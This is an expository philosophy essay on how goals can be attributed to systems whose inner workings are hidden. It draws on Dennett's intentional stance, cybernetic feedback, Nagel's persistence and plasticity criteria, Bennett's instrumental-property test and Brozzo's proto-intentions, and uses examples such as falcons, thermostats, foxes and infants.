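# Attributing goals to systems whose workings are hidden: goal-directed behaviour and the intentional stance

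## What it means to attribute a goal without seeing the mechanism

Attributing a goal to something means describing its behaviour as aimed at an outcome, such as by saying that a missile is seeking an aircraft, a cat is after a bird, or a program is trying to win. People constantly describe things this way, mostly each other, and usually know little about the processes inside the thing they describe. Philosophers of mind and biology, and more recently AI researchers, have asked what these descriptions mean and what evidence could support them.

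A birdwatcher sees a falcon drop towards a pigeon and says that the falcon is trying to catch it. What would make her statement true? The falcon need not succeed, since it can try and miss. Behaviour can also have results that are not goals. In an example from Brozzo's *Ascribing Proto-Intentions* (2022), someone reaches for a teacup and accidentally spills the tea. The movements caused the spill, but they were aimed at picking up the cup.

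A birdwatcher who says that a falcon is trying to catch a pigeon may have seen only a few seconds of flight. Her statement might be true because a state in the falcon's brain represents catching the pigeon and steers the bird towards doing so. It might also be true because of the pattern of the flight, in which the falcon turns whenever the pigeon turns. Some philosophers look instead to the selection or learning that shaped the behaviour. Others look to the observer, for whom the description is justified because it predicts what the bird does next.

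### Functions, goals and desires

A function is what a part or trait is for, as the heart is for pumping blood. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, calls the selected-effects theory a mainstream view in the philosophy of biology. According to this theory, a component's function is to do whatever selection preserved it for doing. A function sets a standard, so a heart can work well or badly. Butlin contrasts this with a glacier, which affects its surroundings but cannot do so correctly or incorrectly. Something can also persist because of its effects without having a function. Butlin repeats an old counterexample from the philosopher Christopher Boorse, in which a hose leaks gas and the fumes overcome everyone who comes to mend it. The leak lasts because it poisons people, but that is not its function.

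A goal is an outcome that a whole system, or one of its actions, is directed at, whether or not the system achieves it. Butlin argues that the heart has a function without being an agent that pursues anything. Functions and goals can conflict within one body. For example, a hunger striker's stomach still has the function of digesting food, while the striker's goal is to eat nothing.

Usage in the literature is looser than this. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal‐directedness*, notes that it is natural to say a functioning kidney has the goal of helping to moderate the water content of the blood. His book *Teleology* (2024) counts snake plants and thermostats as arguably goal-directed, and allows that the water cycle might be too. It also links goal-directedness to function. If a thermostat is a goal-directed system, it makes sense to say that the metal strip inside it has the function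 of gauging temperature. Butlin's usage is much narrower. For him a system has goals only if its outputs were shaped by a learning process that was sensitive to their later effects. A thermostat therefore arguably has a goal on Tugby's usage but not on Butlin's, although the two would agree on every fact about how it works. The definition of a goal given above does not settle which systems have goals.

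A desire is a mental state. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* distinguishes desire from belief by "direction of fit". A belief is supposed to match the world and is false if it doesn't, whereas the world is supposed to come to match a desire, which is unsatisfied until then. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) follows a long tradition in philosophy and computer science in defining desires as representations of a target state, or as rankings of such states.

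People often use the word "goal" for both the outcome and the mental state. *Motor representation in goal ascription* points this out and reserves the word for the outcome. In that usage, the falcon's goal is the captured pigeon, and its desire, if it has one, is something in the falcon. Behaviour can have a goal in this sense without any mental state representing the outcome, as with a mechanical arm Brozzo describes, whose movements are directed at lifting a teacup. A desire can also exist without behaviour aimed at satisfying it, as when a thirsty person wants a drink but stays on the couch because some other desire is stronger.

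### Working definitions

A few more terms are needed, and a dog that scratches at the back door can illustrate most of them.

An *opaque mechanism* is an inner process that observers cannot inspect, or can inspect but not yet interpret. A dog's brain is opaque to its owner because she cannot see it. It would remain largely opaque to a vet with a scanner, who could record the brain's activity but could not tell from the recording what the dog's goal was.

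An outcome has the *goal property* if it is a goal of some system. When the door opens, the dog gets into the garden and cold air gets into the kitchen. Being in the garden has the goal property because it is the dog's goal, while the cold kitchen is a side effect.

A *goal-functional property* is a feature of behaviour that marks it as directed at an outcome and that an observer can find without knowing the mechanism. For example, a dog scratches, whines, then tries the front door, and stops once it is outside. Its persistence and change of route are goal-functional properties.

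Both labels are working names, not established terms. *Motor representation in goal ascription* separates "functional" from "representational" goal ascription, a distinction it credits to Gallese and Sinigaglia, but that distinction classifies the ways an observer ascribes goals, not the features of the behaviour observed.

A *proto-attitude* is a state that is simpler than a belief, desire or intention but serves some of the same functions. Brozzo cites the example of registration, a term from the philosopher Stephen Butterfill and the psychologist Ian Apperly. Registration is a relation between an individual, an object and a place, and it is correct if the object is in that place. A dog that goes straight to the sofa for its ball may register the ball as being there without having a belief about it.

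*Inheritance* is the relation in which an outcome, action or subgoal is a goal because of an attitude or proto-attitude directed at an outcome. If a woman wants tea, having tea is a goal of hers, and so is having a full kettle. If she decides on water instead, the full kettle stops being a goal, though nothing about the kettle has changed.

### Three stances towards a system

The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known account of how to predict a system's behaviour without knowing its mechanism. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he distinguished three stances that an observer can adopt and switch between at will. He restated them in *True Believers* (1981).

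An observer who takes the *physical stance* predicts what a thing will do from its physical constitution and the laws of nature. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. According to Dennett, it is a dogma of the physical sciences that this method always works in principle. In practice it often requires far more detail than anyone has, and people tend to fall back on it when something breaks, as they would with an alarm clock filled with liquid helium.

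An observer who takes the *design stance* ignores what a thing is made of and assumes that it will behave as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether a spring or a battery drives it. The prediction relies on what the parts are meant to do, and it fails if one malfunctions. The stance also applies to living things, as when a gardener expects heavy pruning to produce denser foliage.

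From the *intentional stance*, the observer treats the system as a rational agent and predicts that it will do what its beliefs and desires make reasonable. Dennett's 1971 paper has a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and a piece of cheese at another. The observer proceeds as follows:

1. She decides to treat the mouse as rational.
2. She works out what it ought to believe, given its position: there is a cat on the left and cheese on the right.
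3. She works out what it ought to want: to eat the cheese and to avoid the cat.
4. She predicts the action that would serve those desires if those beliefs were true, and so expects the mouse to go right.

Dennett supplies rules for the second and third steps. The observer should assume that the system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. She should also assume that it has basic desires, such as survival, food and the absence of pain, and that it desires whatever it believes is the best means to those ends. She starts by assuming that the system is perfectly rational and revises downward when her predictions fail.

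Attributions of belief and desire depend on each other. A mouse's run to the right is evidence of a desire for cheese only if the mouse believes that the cheese is there, and evidence of that belief only if the mouse wants cheese. Dennett accepts this circularity, but he thinks the attributions are constrained by the creature's evident needs, the regularities in its behaviour and the assumption that natural selection has designed it well.

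Even with those anchors, one run through one hole doesn't settle what the mouse wanted. A mouse that wanted only to get away from the cat, and had not noticed the cheese, would also have gone right. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*, meaning that the same evidence fits several incompatible attributions equally well. Taking the cat away would help, because a mouse that had not noticed the cheese would then have no reason to prefer the right-hand hole.

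In 1971 Dennett claimed only that we can explain and predict the behaviour of some systems by ascribing beliefs and desires to them. He thought that calling these states "belief-analogues" instead of beliefs would make no difference to calculating the behaviour. He later argued that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and in detail is a believer in the fullest sense, though by his own account he had convinced few people.

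### Which comes first, the attitude or the pattern?

A birdwatcher can say that a falcon's goal is to catch a pigeon without settling what makes this true. The falcon may have that goal because it has a desire-like state directed at catching the pigeon. Or it may have such a state only in the sense that its behaviour is organised around catching the pigeon.

Jerry Fodor is the main architect of the computational theory of attitudes. On his theory, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, a creature with a desire has in its brain a physical representation of what it desires, and this representation causes behaviour by playing a particular computational role. Behaviour is then evidence of a goal in roughly the way that a fever is evidence of an infection, and a scientist who could read the falcon's brain could correct a birdwatcher who had inferred its goal from behaviour alone.

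Dispositionalists hold that having an attitude is just being disposed to behave in certain ways, though some also include dispositions to think and feel. On this view, looking inside the falcon would explain what produces its pattern of behaviour, much as a rubber band's material explains why it stretches, but it would not decide whether that pattern amounts to a goal.

The dispositional view faces well-known objections. A patient with locked-in syndrome has beliefs and desires but cannot act on them. A president's sycophant behaves as though she admires him but does not. It is also hard to match a single attitude to a behaviour, because someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry and remembers where the umbrella is. Fodor's side has to account for the fact that people ascribed desires successfully for millennia while holding very different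 views about what a mind is and where it is. He argues from this same success that if the ascriptions keep yielding good predictions, they are probably true, and the states they mention probably exist.

The cases of the locked-in patient and the sycophant are evidence that desires are not the same as outward behaviour. They are weaker evidence that every goal requires a desire, since Brozzo's mechanical arm seems to have a goal without a desire. A person's goals may therefore depend on her attitudes, while a simpler system's goals may depend only on its pattern of behaviour.

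Other positions do not fit neatly on either side of this division. Dennett holds that belief is a perfectly objective phenomenon, but that an observer can discern it only by adopting the intentional stance. Butlin gives weight to history, and accepts that an exact replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not at first be an agent, even though its inner states and dispositions would match the original's. Tugby considers treating goal-directedness as a real disposition that cannot be reduced to statements about what a system would do if circumstances changed. Such statements need exceptions. The falcon would have turned left if the pigeon had, unless it was tired, was dazzled by the sun, or had spotted easier prey. Ending the list with "unless something stopped it from pursuing its goal" assumes the notion that the analysis was supposed to explain.

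The order in which people learn to recognise goals and mental states is separate from the question of what gives a movement its goal. *Motor representation in goal ascription* argues that some ways of ascribing goals could be more basic than ascribing mental states, so an infant might recognise the goal of a reaching hand before it has any idea of desire. The hand's movement might still have that goal because of an intention that the infant cannot yet conceive of.

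Research on AI systems is similarly divided. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) distinguishes methods that estimate goals from behaviour from methods that look for them in a model's internal states. It identifies assumptions in both and concludes that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) likewise treats talk of goals and beliefs as a perspective that an observer may choose to take, and aims to formalise that idea mathematically. *Goal-Directed Behaviour and its Implications for Superintelligence* is more optimistic, and proposes interventions meant to distinguish systems that only appear to have goals from those whose mechanisms store information about their goals.

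### Three questions for each case

We can assess a particular attribution without settling these disputes in general. For a thermostat, a rat or an AI agent, it helps to ask exactly what observers saw, which rival descriptions fit those observations equally well, and what further test would distinguish between those descriptions.

The birdwatcher saw the falcon dive and make a series of turns that matched the pigeon's. A bird hunting for food would fly like that, and for those few seconds, so might a bird driving an intruder away from its nest. A falcon following a simple steering rule, which keeps the pigeon at a fixed point in its field of view, would also be expected to fly this way. Following the rule could be how the falcon hunts, so the rule is compatible with the claim that the falcon is after the pigeon. It is an alternative only to the further claim that the falcon's brain represents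 a captured pigeon. To tell hunting from defence, the birdwatcher could see whether the chase continues once the pigeon is well clear of the nest. To test whether the falcon relies only on the steering rule, the birdwatcher could see what it does when the pigeon disappears behind a barn. The rule gives no direction once the pigeon is out of sight, so a falcon that flew round to meet it on the far side would be relying on something more than the rule.

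## The thermostat and the hunting animal: signs of a goal in behaviour

The same simple steering rule might guide a falcon or a missile. Modern attempts to define goals by behaviour began with work on weapons. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build an anti-aircraft predictor, which would use tracking data to forecast where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, this work led to a short paper that was central to the founding of cybernetics, a field that studied complex systems and flourished from the late 1940s into the 1960s.

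In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow proposed to study any object, living or not, through the changes it produces in its surroundings, the outside events that change it, and the relation between the two. They deliberately left out its internal structure. They called behaviour purposeful if it may be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches a definite relation in time or space to some other object or event. They conceded that "may be interpreted" is vague, and relied partly on examples. Clocks and guns serve their users' purposes but are not purposeful in themselves, because a clock's movement has no final condition and a gun can be fired at random. A torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is purposeful in itself.

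The torpedo steers by negative feedback, correcting the gap between its present position and its target, so an error to the left produces a turn to the right. Rosenblueth and colleagues used the word "teleological" only for purposeful behaviour controlled in this way. A snake's strike at a frog is not teleological in this sense, because it is over before a signal from the frog could alter it. They also graded feedback behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba merely follows the source it reacts to, while a cat chasing a mouse runs to where the mouse will be.

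### Persistence and plasticity

Feedback is a kind of mechanism, and several philosophers wanted a description of goal-directed behaviour that didn't depend so heavily on what was inside. Gerd Sommerhoff in 1950, R. B. Braithwaite in 1953 and Ernest Nagel in 1961 worked with two features of outward behaviour, which Tugby summarises as follows:

- *Plasticity*: a system is plastic with respect to an outcome if and only if it reaches that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths.
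- *Persistence*: a system is persistent with respect to an outcome if and only if, when a disturbance within a certain range occurs inside or outside it, it makes compensating changes that keep it on a causal path to that outcome.

A disturbance here is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system had not compensated. Both definitions deliberately avoid the words "goal" and "purpose". Nagel believed that scientists could in principle restate everything they say about goals in terms of ordinary causes. An observer can check for both features without opening up the system, which makes them goal-functional properties.

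The three philosophers used the idea in different ways. Braithwaite relied on plasticity, and counted entirely different environments among the different starting positions. Sommerhoff defined his central notions by what would happen if circumstances were different. Nagel's version, which Tugby sets out in detail in *Teleology*, is more formal. It involves a system S, its environment E and a state G of the system. S has parts A, B, C and so on, each in some state, and the list (Ax, By, Cz) gives the condition of the whole system at a moment. A further variable, Fw, gives the condition of the environment. A *primary variation* is a change in one of these variables that would take S out of G if the others stayed the same. S is directed towards G if, when a primary variation within a certain range occurs, its parts change so that S stays in G or moves back towards it.

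A thermostat fits this scheme. Let G be a room temperature between 66 and 70 degrees Fahrenheit, and suppose that on a mild evening the room loses heat at 3 kilowatts. A 10-kilowatt furnace makes up the loss by running 30 per cent of the time. Then the wind rises and the loss doubles. If the furnace kept running 30 per cent of the time, the room would leave G, so the wind is a primary variation. But the room now cools to 66 degrees sooner, so the switch closes sooner, the furnace runs 60 per cent of the time, and the room stays in G. The system persists in this way until the loss exceeds 10 kilowatts. It is also plastic, since it will bring the room into G from 45 degrees after a winter holiday or from 65 after someone has opened a window.

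A homing missile is plastic because it can reach the same aircraft from many launch positions along many paths, and persistent because it turns when the aircraft turns. It can still miss, for example when the aircraft turns more tightly than the missile's fins allow. Nagel accepted that directedness comes in degrees, and measured it by the range of variations a system can compensate for.

These definitions do not depend on what anyone built the system to do. Rosenblueth and Wiener pointed out in a 1950 paper that a weapon could turn out to seek victims its designer never meant it to harm.

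### A ball in a bowl

A marble flicked in a bowl rolls up the side, comes back and settles at the bottom. It does so from any starting point and after a flick in any direction, so its return to the bottom is plastic and persistent. Yet hardly anyone would call resting there its goal. Nagel admitted that nearly every process that restores an equilibrium meets both conditions.

Nagel's remedy was to require that the variables governing the system be independent, so that the value of one at a given moment leaves the others free. A marble in a bowl fails this test because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that returns it. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau asks which variables Nagel had in mind and gives a counterexample to each reading he considers. If any two variables will do, a pendulum hanging from a rubber band counts as goal-directed, because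 the band's length varies with the temperature, which varies independently of gravity. If both variables must be forces that restore the system, a steel pendulum with a magnet under it counts. Requiring the restoring forces to be coordinated as well excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes one of Nagel's own examples, the system that keeps the blood at about 90 per cent water. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it, but each responds to the concentration in the blood and not directly to the other.

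Nagel's later version made an exception for any balance the system itself produces. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as a steam engine speeds up and so reduce the steam supply. If an engineer unhitches the arms, they can be at any spread at any engine speed, so the balance depends on how the machine is put together and not on the laws of nature alone. Bedau replies that the same is true of a marble in a bowl, because nothing brings the marble back once someone has smashed the bowl. He attributes the whole problem to trying to describe goals without mentioning value.

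Requiring negative feedback would exclude the marble more simply, because nothing in the bowl detects where the marble is. But feedback is internal to a system, so an observer who cannot look inside would have to infer it from behaviour, and the marble already passes the behavioural tests.

Tugby mentions the more relaxed option of accepting that the marble is goal-directed to a very low degree. The marble returns to the bottom only while it remains in the bowl, whereas a missile copes with a much wider range of disturbances. Nagel had worried that a concept that applies to nearly every process would be useless. This is a good objection to a yes-or-no concept but a weaker one to a scale, which can still distinguish a marble from a missile when both score above zero.

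### Failed goals, missing objects and side effects

Persistence and plasticity describe systems that reach their goals, but many goal-directed systems fail to. Rosenblueth and colleagues describe a machine that steers towards a moving light but overcorrects. Each overshoot produces a stronger signal from the other side, so the swings grow and the machine misses. They compare it with a patient with a damaged cerebellum who tries to drink a glass of water. His hand swings more and more widely as it nears his mouth, until the water spills. The machine's goal seems clear enough, even though the machine never reaches the light by any route.

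Even if failed behaviour can count as goal-directed because behaviour of its kind often succeeds, the observer still has to say which outcome it was directed at. The philosopher Israel Scheffler imagined a cat crouching at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The cat may be after a mouse, but the same crouch is compatible with other goals. Tugby's example is his baby son crying at night while the baby's parents sleep through it. The unanswered crying does not settle whether he was after milk, play or a cuddle. The problem is more than a shortage of evidence, because if patterns of behaviour are all that make it true that a system has a goal, and the patterns fit several goals, there is no further fact about which goal it has.

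Sometimes the object of a goal does not exist, as when scientists search for a chemical element that isn't real. No path leads to its discovery, so the search cannot be plastic with respect to discovering it, and the element sends back no signals that the scientists could use to correct their course. Some theorists have therefore required a goal-directed system to contain a representation of its goal. On Frederick Adams's account, the position of a thermostat's dial represents the target temperature whether or not the room ever reaches it. Tugby doubts that a thermostat represents anything, except in the sense that people can read its dial. The proposal is plausible for the scientists, but it adds an inner state when their outward behaviour was supposed to be enough to show their goal.

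Side effects raise a different problem. If an outcome always accompanies the goal, a system that is plastic and persistent with respect to one will be plastic and persistent with respect to the other. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, discusses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright, in which freshwater plankton move up and down each day. Wright took their goal to be a steady level of light. Their oxygen supply, which he thought varied with the sunlight, stays steady as a result. In a pond, the movements look equally well directed at either outcome, but a lamp over a tank can pull them apart. If the plankton follow the lamp when the oxygen has not changed, light is what they are tracking. (Okasha notes that the benefit of the behaviour is probably escape from predators and not oxygen, but the test works the same way.)

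The same kind of test gives an awkward result for the thermostat. If someone holds a candle under the sensor on a cold night, the heating stays off and the room keeps getting colder. The device keeps its own sensor near 68 degrees, and this usually keeps the room warm too. A test also can't always isolate one outcome as the goal. A fox's digging leads to a catch, the catch to a meal and the meal to survival, and Okasha suspects that choosing one of these outcomes as "the" goal is partly a matter of convention.

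### What the system would have done

No mouse appeared at the mousehole, but if one had, the cat would have chased it. So perhaps a system's goal depends on what it would do in circumstances that may never arise. Philosophers call statements of this form counterfactuals, and Tugby thinks they offer the best hope of defining goals without using the notion of a goal. He argues that they still run into counterexamples, and that philosophers later met the same kinds of counterexample in another project in metaphysics.

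That project was to define dispositions, such as fragility or solubility, by counterfactuals. On the simplest proposal, a wire is live if and only if touching it with a conductor would make current flow from it. The philosopher C. B. Martin imagined a device, an "electro-fink", that cuts the power at the instant of contact. The wire is live until a conductor touches it, but the counterfactual is false. Tugby gives a parallel case for the cat. Suppose its owner would offer it salmon the moment a mouse appeared. The cat would lose interest in the mouse, which would escape, even though the cat had been waiting for one.

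David Lewis tried to save the definition of dispositions by requiring the object to keep the internal property underlying the disposition for long enough to respond. A similar condition for goals could require the cat to keep its relevant psychological and physical properties until the chase is over. This deals with the salmon but not with interference from outside. A pile of uranium above the critical mass is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, and boron rods prevent the reaction without changing the uranium itself. Similarly, strange shadows might disorient a bird of prey and make it miss without changing its goal.

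In other counterexamples, the counterfactual is true but the disposition is absent. Lewis described a polystyrene dish that makes a noise when struck, which so annoys a man nearby that he tears the dish apart. The dish would break if struck, but it is not fragile. Scheffler had noticed something similar about the cat. If a bowl of cream had appeared, the cat would have gone after that too, but it was not crouching at the mousehole to get cream.

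Adding "provided that nothing interferes" has the same problem as the falcon's list of exceptions, which can be completed only by mentioning the goal. One of the more promising proposals about dispositions requires only that the response would occur in a suitable proportion of cases. The owner with the salmon would then count as a rare exception for the cat. The proposal would not help with the cream, because the cat would pursue it in most cases where it appeared.

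These examples count against counterfactuals as a definition of goals more than as evidence for them. Releasing a mouse is still a good way to find out what the cat is waiting for, as is repeating the test when there is no salmon around. Tugby objects to the order of explanation. He favours the view that the cat would chase a mouse because it has the goal, rather than that it has the goal because it would chase a mouse.

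Tugby's alternative treats goal-directedness as a *power*, a real property directed at an outcome even if the outcome never occurs. Salt in a dry jar is still soluble, and many metaphysicians now think that its solubility is a feature of the salt that explains what it would do in water. Tugby proposes that a goal is what a complex system's power is directed at when the power has a plastic and persistent profile, meaning that it can be exercised from many starting points and can get around obstacles. An animal whose hunt fails can therefore still have had the goal of catching prey, just as salt can be soluble without dissolving. Persistence and plasticity remain good evidence of a goal, but they are not what having a goal consists in. Okasha draws a similar distinction when he criticises Nagel for confusing how people can tell that a process has a goal with what makes it have one.

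The proposal has problems, some of which Tugby acknowledges. People pursue impossible goals, but it is unclear how a system could have a power to bring about something impossible. If the threshold for a plastic and persistent profile is low, nearly every power will count as goal-directed, including the marble's. The cat also has both a power to pursue mice and a power to pursue cream, so the account still needs to explain which one the cat is exercising when it crouches.

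### Acting because the action would work

Charles Taylor approached the matter differently in *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964). Instead of asking whether a system tends to end up in a certain state, he asked what explains each thing it does along the way. Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, takes from Taylor the idea of an *instrumental property*, which he writes with a stroke:

*x* is A/G if and only if, given *x*'s build and present situation, doing A soon would bring it into condition G shortly afterwards.

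Here A is something the animal can do and G is a condition it might come to be in, such as eating. An animal has G as a goal if a reliable generalisation of this form holds of it:

For any A within its physical competence, whenever the animal is A/G, it does A.

Consider a fox on three evenings, with eating as G.

| Situation | Instrumental property of the fox | What the fox does |
|---|---|---|
| A rabbit is feeding in long grass | stalk/eating | stalks |
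| A rabbit is in a shallow burrow | dig/eating | digs |
| A rabbit is across a stream | swim/eating | swims |

Stalking, digging and swimming have little in common as movements, but they belong together because each was what would lead to a meal on the evening the fox did it. The generalisation also explains each act by a fact about the fox's situation before it acted. Before the fox digs, it is already dig/eating, meaning that its situation is one in which digging would lead to a meal. The explanation therefore doesn't require the future meal to cause the digging.

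The word "whenever" helps distinguish goals from side effects. Digging for rabbits always leaves the fox muddy, but muddiness is not its goal, because the fox could dig and get muddy in every wet field it crosses, and it usually walks on without digging.

As it stands, the generalisation is false of every real animal. Bennett offers to prove this by resolving to feed an animal if and only if it lies down and stands up three times in quick succession. This routine would now get the animal a meal, but the animal will not perform it, because it has no way of knowing that it would work. The generalisation must therefore be that the animal acts when it has the information that it is A/G. Bennett calls this belief-like state registration, in a sense older than Butterfill and Apperly's. In a later formulation, the animal acts on sensory evidence that A would bring about G. Evidence can mislead,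 so this version covers a fox whose goal is a meal but which digs at an empty burrow because the burrow still smells of rabbit.

### One mechanism or many

A thermostat satisfies a generalisation of the same form. Roughly, it closes its switch whenever doing so would bring the room closer to 68 degrees. Bennett, in *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, thinks that philosophers can learn something from describing a thermostat this way, but that the description is false. A mechanical statement covers all the same behaviour: cooling to 66 degrees closes the switch, and warming to 70 opens it. This statement does not mention 68 degrees as a goal or require anything like a belief or desire. Where one mechanical generalisation covers everything that one goal generalisation does, Bennett holds that we should prefer the mechanical one, because it is more basic and uses concepts that apply more widely.

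Bennett's test is therefore whether a class of behaviour that falls under one goal also falls under one mechanism. A single mechanism, in his sense, links one kind of stimulus to one kind of movement, both of which can be described without mentioning evidence or results. Stimuli or movements that differ only in the values of a few parameters count as one kind. His example is a chameleon that flicks out its tongue at a fly. If we learn that the fly's distance triggers the flick and its position sets the direction, Bennett expects a thoughtful person to say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and stop thinking that the chameleon acted on a desire and a belief.

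The marble fails the test because the same laws of motion explain its every return to the bottom of the bowl. The magnetic pendulum should fail too, since Bennett suggests that even two or three mechanical generalisations together may be preferable to a single goal generalisation. A homing missile probably also fails if the direction of the target simply sets the angle of its fins. So would a falcon, if its hunting consisted only of following the steering rule. This verdict is stricter than Nagel's, and anyone who thinks missiles obviously have goals will count it against Bennett.

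Hunting animals usually behave much less uniformly. To get food, an animal may run, dodge, climb, dig, swim, bite or keep perfectly still, using different muscles or the same ones in different ways, in response to many sights, smells and sounds. All these stimuli are evidence that some action would lead to food, and all these movements are likely to get it. Bennett finds it unbelievable that a single physiological mechanism covers exactly these cases. The goal generalisation is useful here because it groups together behaviour that no mechanical generalisation groups, and lets us predict, for example, that the animal will somehow go after a particular rabbit.

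An observer can apply the test by changing the conditions. Suppose an animal makes a certain movement whenever it meets a certain smell, which usually comes from leopards, and the movement usually gets the animal away from them. The behaviour might be aimed at avoiding leopards, or it might be a fixed response to the smell. Bennett advises arranging for the animal to see or hear a leopard without smelling it, and blocking the usual escape so that only a different movement would work. If the animal still gets away from leopards, either at once or after a few trials to learn from, that supports attributing the goal to it. If it responds only to the smell and only with the old movement, a fixed response explains the behaviour without a goal.

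The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objected that a creature with only one way of catching flies could still want to catch them. Bennett answers that it depends on what "one way" means. A creature that makes one kind of movement in response to one kind of stimulus does not strike him as wanting anything, but if many kinds of clue prompt that movement, their variety is enough for the creature to pass his test. He also treats the test as a matter of degree, so a goal explanation for a system with a handful of mechanisms might be permissible but not very good.

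A goal does not explain an animal's behaviour just because the animal has many mechanisms that serve it. Bennett imagines a man, Joe, who hates about forty of the cities he knows, each for a separate reason. By coincidence, these are exactly the ones whose governments have a ward system. That generalisation is true, but it does not explain why Joe hates Detroit or give any reason to expect him to hate the next such city. An animal could, in principle, have dozens of food-getting mechanisms by the same sort of accident. Evolution usually rules this out, since natural selection kept the mechanisms because they got food, and an animal with many of them probably has others that nobody has yet observed. Learning also rules it out. If a fox drops methods that fail and keeps ones that work, an observer can expect it to pursue rabbits in ways she has never seen it use.

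### Whether goals depend on ignorance

For Bennett, a goal explanation is legitimate only where no single mechanism covers the behaviour. What matters is whether such a mechanism exists, not whether anyone knows of it. He made this point in reply to Donald Davidson, who took him to imply something like the view that a creature could lose its claim to be acting on thoughts and wants because somebody discovered the mechanism. A zoologist who finds the single circuit behind a chameleon's behaviour learns that the earlier description of it as having a goal was mistaken all along. Likewise, nobody knows in detail what goes on in a fox's nervous system, but learning more would not by itself take away the fox's goals.

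An observer who cannot see inside an animal can therefore be wrong about its goals, but she can do better than guess. The more varied the stimuli and movements, the less likely it is that one mechanism accounts for the behaviour. This variety must be judged from the animal's point of view. A dozen situations in which other animals are frightened may look different to a person, while the animal responds to the same smell in all of them.

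Suppose a neuroscientist had a list of every mechanism in the fox, with thousands of entries, each linking a kind of stimulus to a kind of movement. She could explain any single movement in more depth than a gamekeeper could, and Bennett would not dispute that. But the list alone would not show which entries have to do with food and which with mates or shelter. To sort them, she would have to ask which movements lead to eating in which circumstances, and she would then be using the goal generalisation again. The best reply to the worry is therefore that goal talk would still be useful even if we knew every mechanism. Bennett allows that people may fall back on goals when they lack a chemical explanation, but he thinks it would be sad if that were the best defence of belief and desire.

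Bennett counts two mechanisms as distinct if they link different kinds of stimulus to different kinds of movement, even if they share most of their matter. The fox's brain therefore need not be a single mechanism like the thermostat, even though it is one organ. Some cases remain unclear because Bennett does not say how many adjustable parameters a single mechanism may have. A missile that steers by one angle clearly has one mechanism. But if a missile weighed hundreds of readings to set its course, engineers with its full blueprints could still disagree about whether it had one complicated mechanism or many simple ones.

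## The reaching hand and the lever-pressing rat: goals that come from a state simpler than desire

Someone watches a hand move towards a teacup and understands that its owner is trying to pick the cup up. In *Ascribing Proto-Intentions*, Brozzo writes that theorists have mostly explained this understanding in one of two ways. Either the observer attributes an intention to the person, such as the intention to drink some tea, or the observer connects the movement with its likely outcome and attributes no mental state. Brozzo proposes an account between these two, which also suggests how an infant's or an animal's own movements could have a goal without depending on anything as elaborate as a human intention.

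Intentions are elaborate states because, as the philosopher Michael Bratman held, a person's intention should be consistent with all her other intentions and beliefs. Suppose a writer intends to spend tomorrow on a book chapter, and a friend invites her for a walk. She can't do both. Her doctor has told her to exercise and she intends to follow his advice, but the book is already overdue. Any of her other beliefs and plans might also bear on the decision. Desires don't have to be consistent in this way, since she can want to write and also want to walk without being irrational.

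### Proto-intentions

A *proto-intention* is like an intention in that it represents an outcome, is fulfilled only if the world comes to match it, and helps to make the world match. But it has to be consistent with less. On Brozzo's definition, a proto-intention should not conflict with another proto-intention linked to it as means to end, or with the individual's information about how to achieve the end in the present circumstances. A chimpanzee about to walk straight towards a companion should give up the straight route if a fallen tree blocks it, but it doesn't have to check the route against its plans for tomorrow.

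Brozzo takes the idea of such local norms from the philosopher Susan Hurley, who thought that animals could have reasons for acting in some contexts and not in others. Hurley conjectured that a chimpanzee who knows that A is dominant over B, and B over C, might work out that A is dominant over C, but be unable to work out that one tree has more fruit than another by comparing each with a third. It could then use information about dominance flexibly in pursuing its goals, but not information about amounts of fruit.

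Infants are Brozzo's other case. In a 1995 experiment, György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed one-year-olds an animation in which a small circle jumped over an obstacle to reach a large circle. They then removed the obstacle. The infants looked longer when the small circle still jumped than when it went straight across. Psychologists take longer looking as a sign of surprise. In 2005, Tanya Behne and colleagues tested infants aged 6 to 18 months with an adult who failed to hand over an object. From 9 months, the infants were more impatient with an adult who was unwilling to pass it than with one who kept dropping it.

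Brozzo thinks it highly implausible that a 9-month-old could attribute a full intention, because the infant would have to grasp how the intention must fit with everything else the adult believes and intends. Adults don't need to attribute a full intention either when they only want to know whether someone is clumsy or unwilling. Attributing a proto-intention requires only comparing a few ways, typically two, of reaching one outcome.

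This argument assumes that infants attribute some mental state, and Brozzo defends that assumption only as a possibility nobody has ruled out. Gergely and Csibra later explained the circle experiment without that assumption. On their view, the infants related the movement, the outcome and the obstacle to one another and judged which route made sense. Both experiments also concern what infants understand about others, so they leave open whether infants or chimpanzees themselves act on proto-intentions. Brozzo relies mainly on Hurley's conjecture for that claim.

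### A wanting state and an informing state

Woodfield (1976) set out to give a single account of goals in people, animals and machines. According to Okasha, Woodfield's core concept of goal-directed behaviour involves wanting to achieve a goal, and a broader concept covers any process produced by an inner state suitably analogous to wanting. A goal is therefore the object of a desire or of a sufficiently similar state.

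This account handles several cases that were difficult for definitions based on outward behaviour. A cat crouching at a mousehole is after a mouse and not cream, even though it would also pursue cream, because the state that keeps it crouching is directed at a mouse. Scientists can search for an element that doesn't exist, because a state they are already in guides the search. But anyone who holds this account must specify how much like a desire a state has to be. Nagel objected that a tadpole's development into a frog is directed at a goal, yet nothing in its genetic material usefully resembles a desire or a belief.

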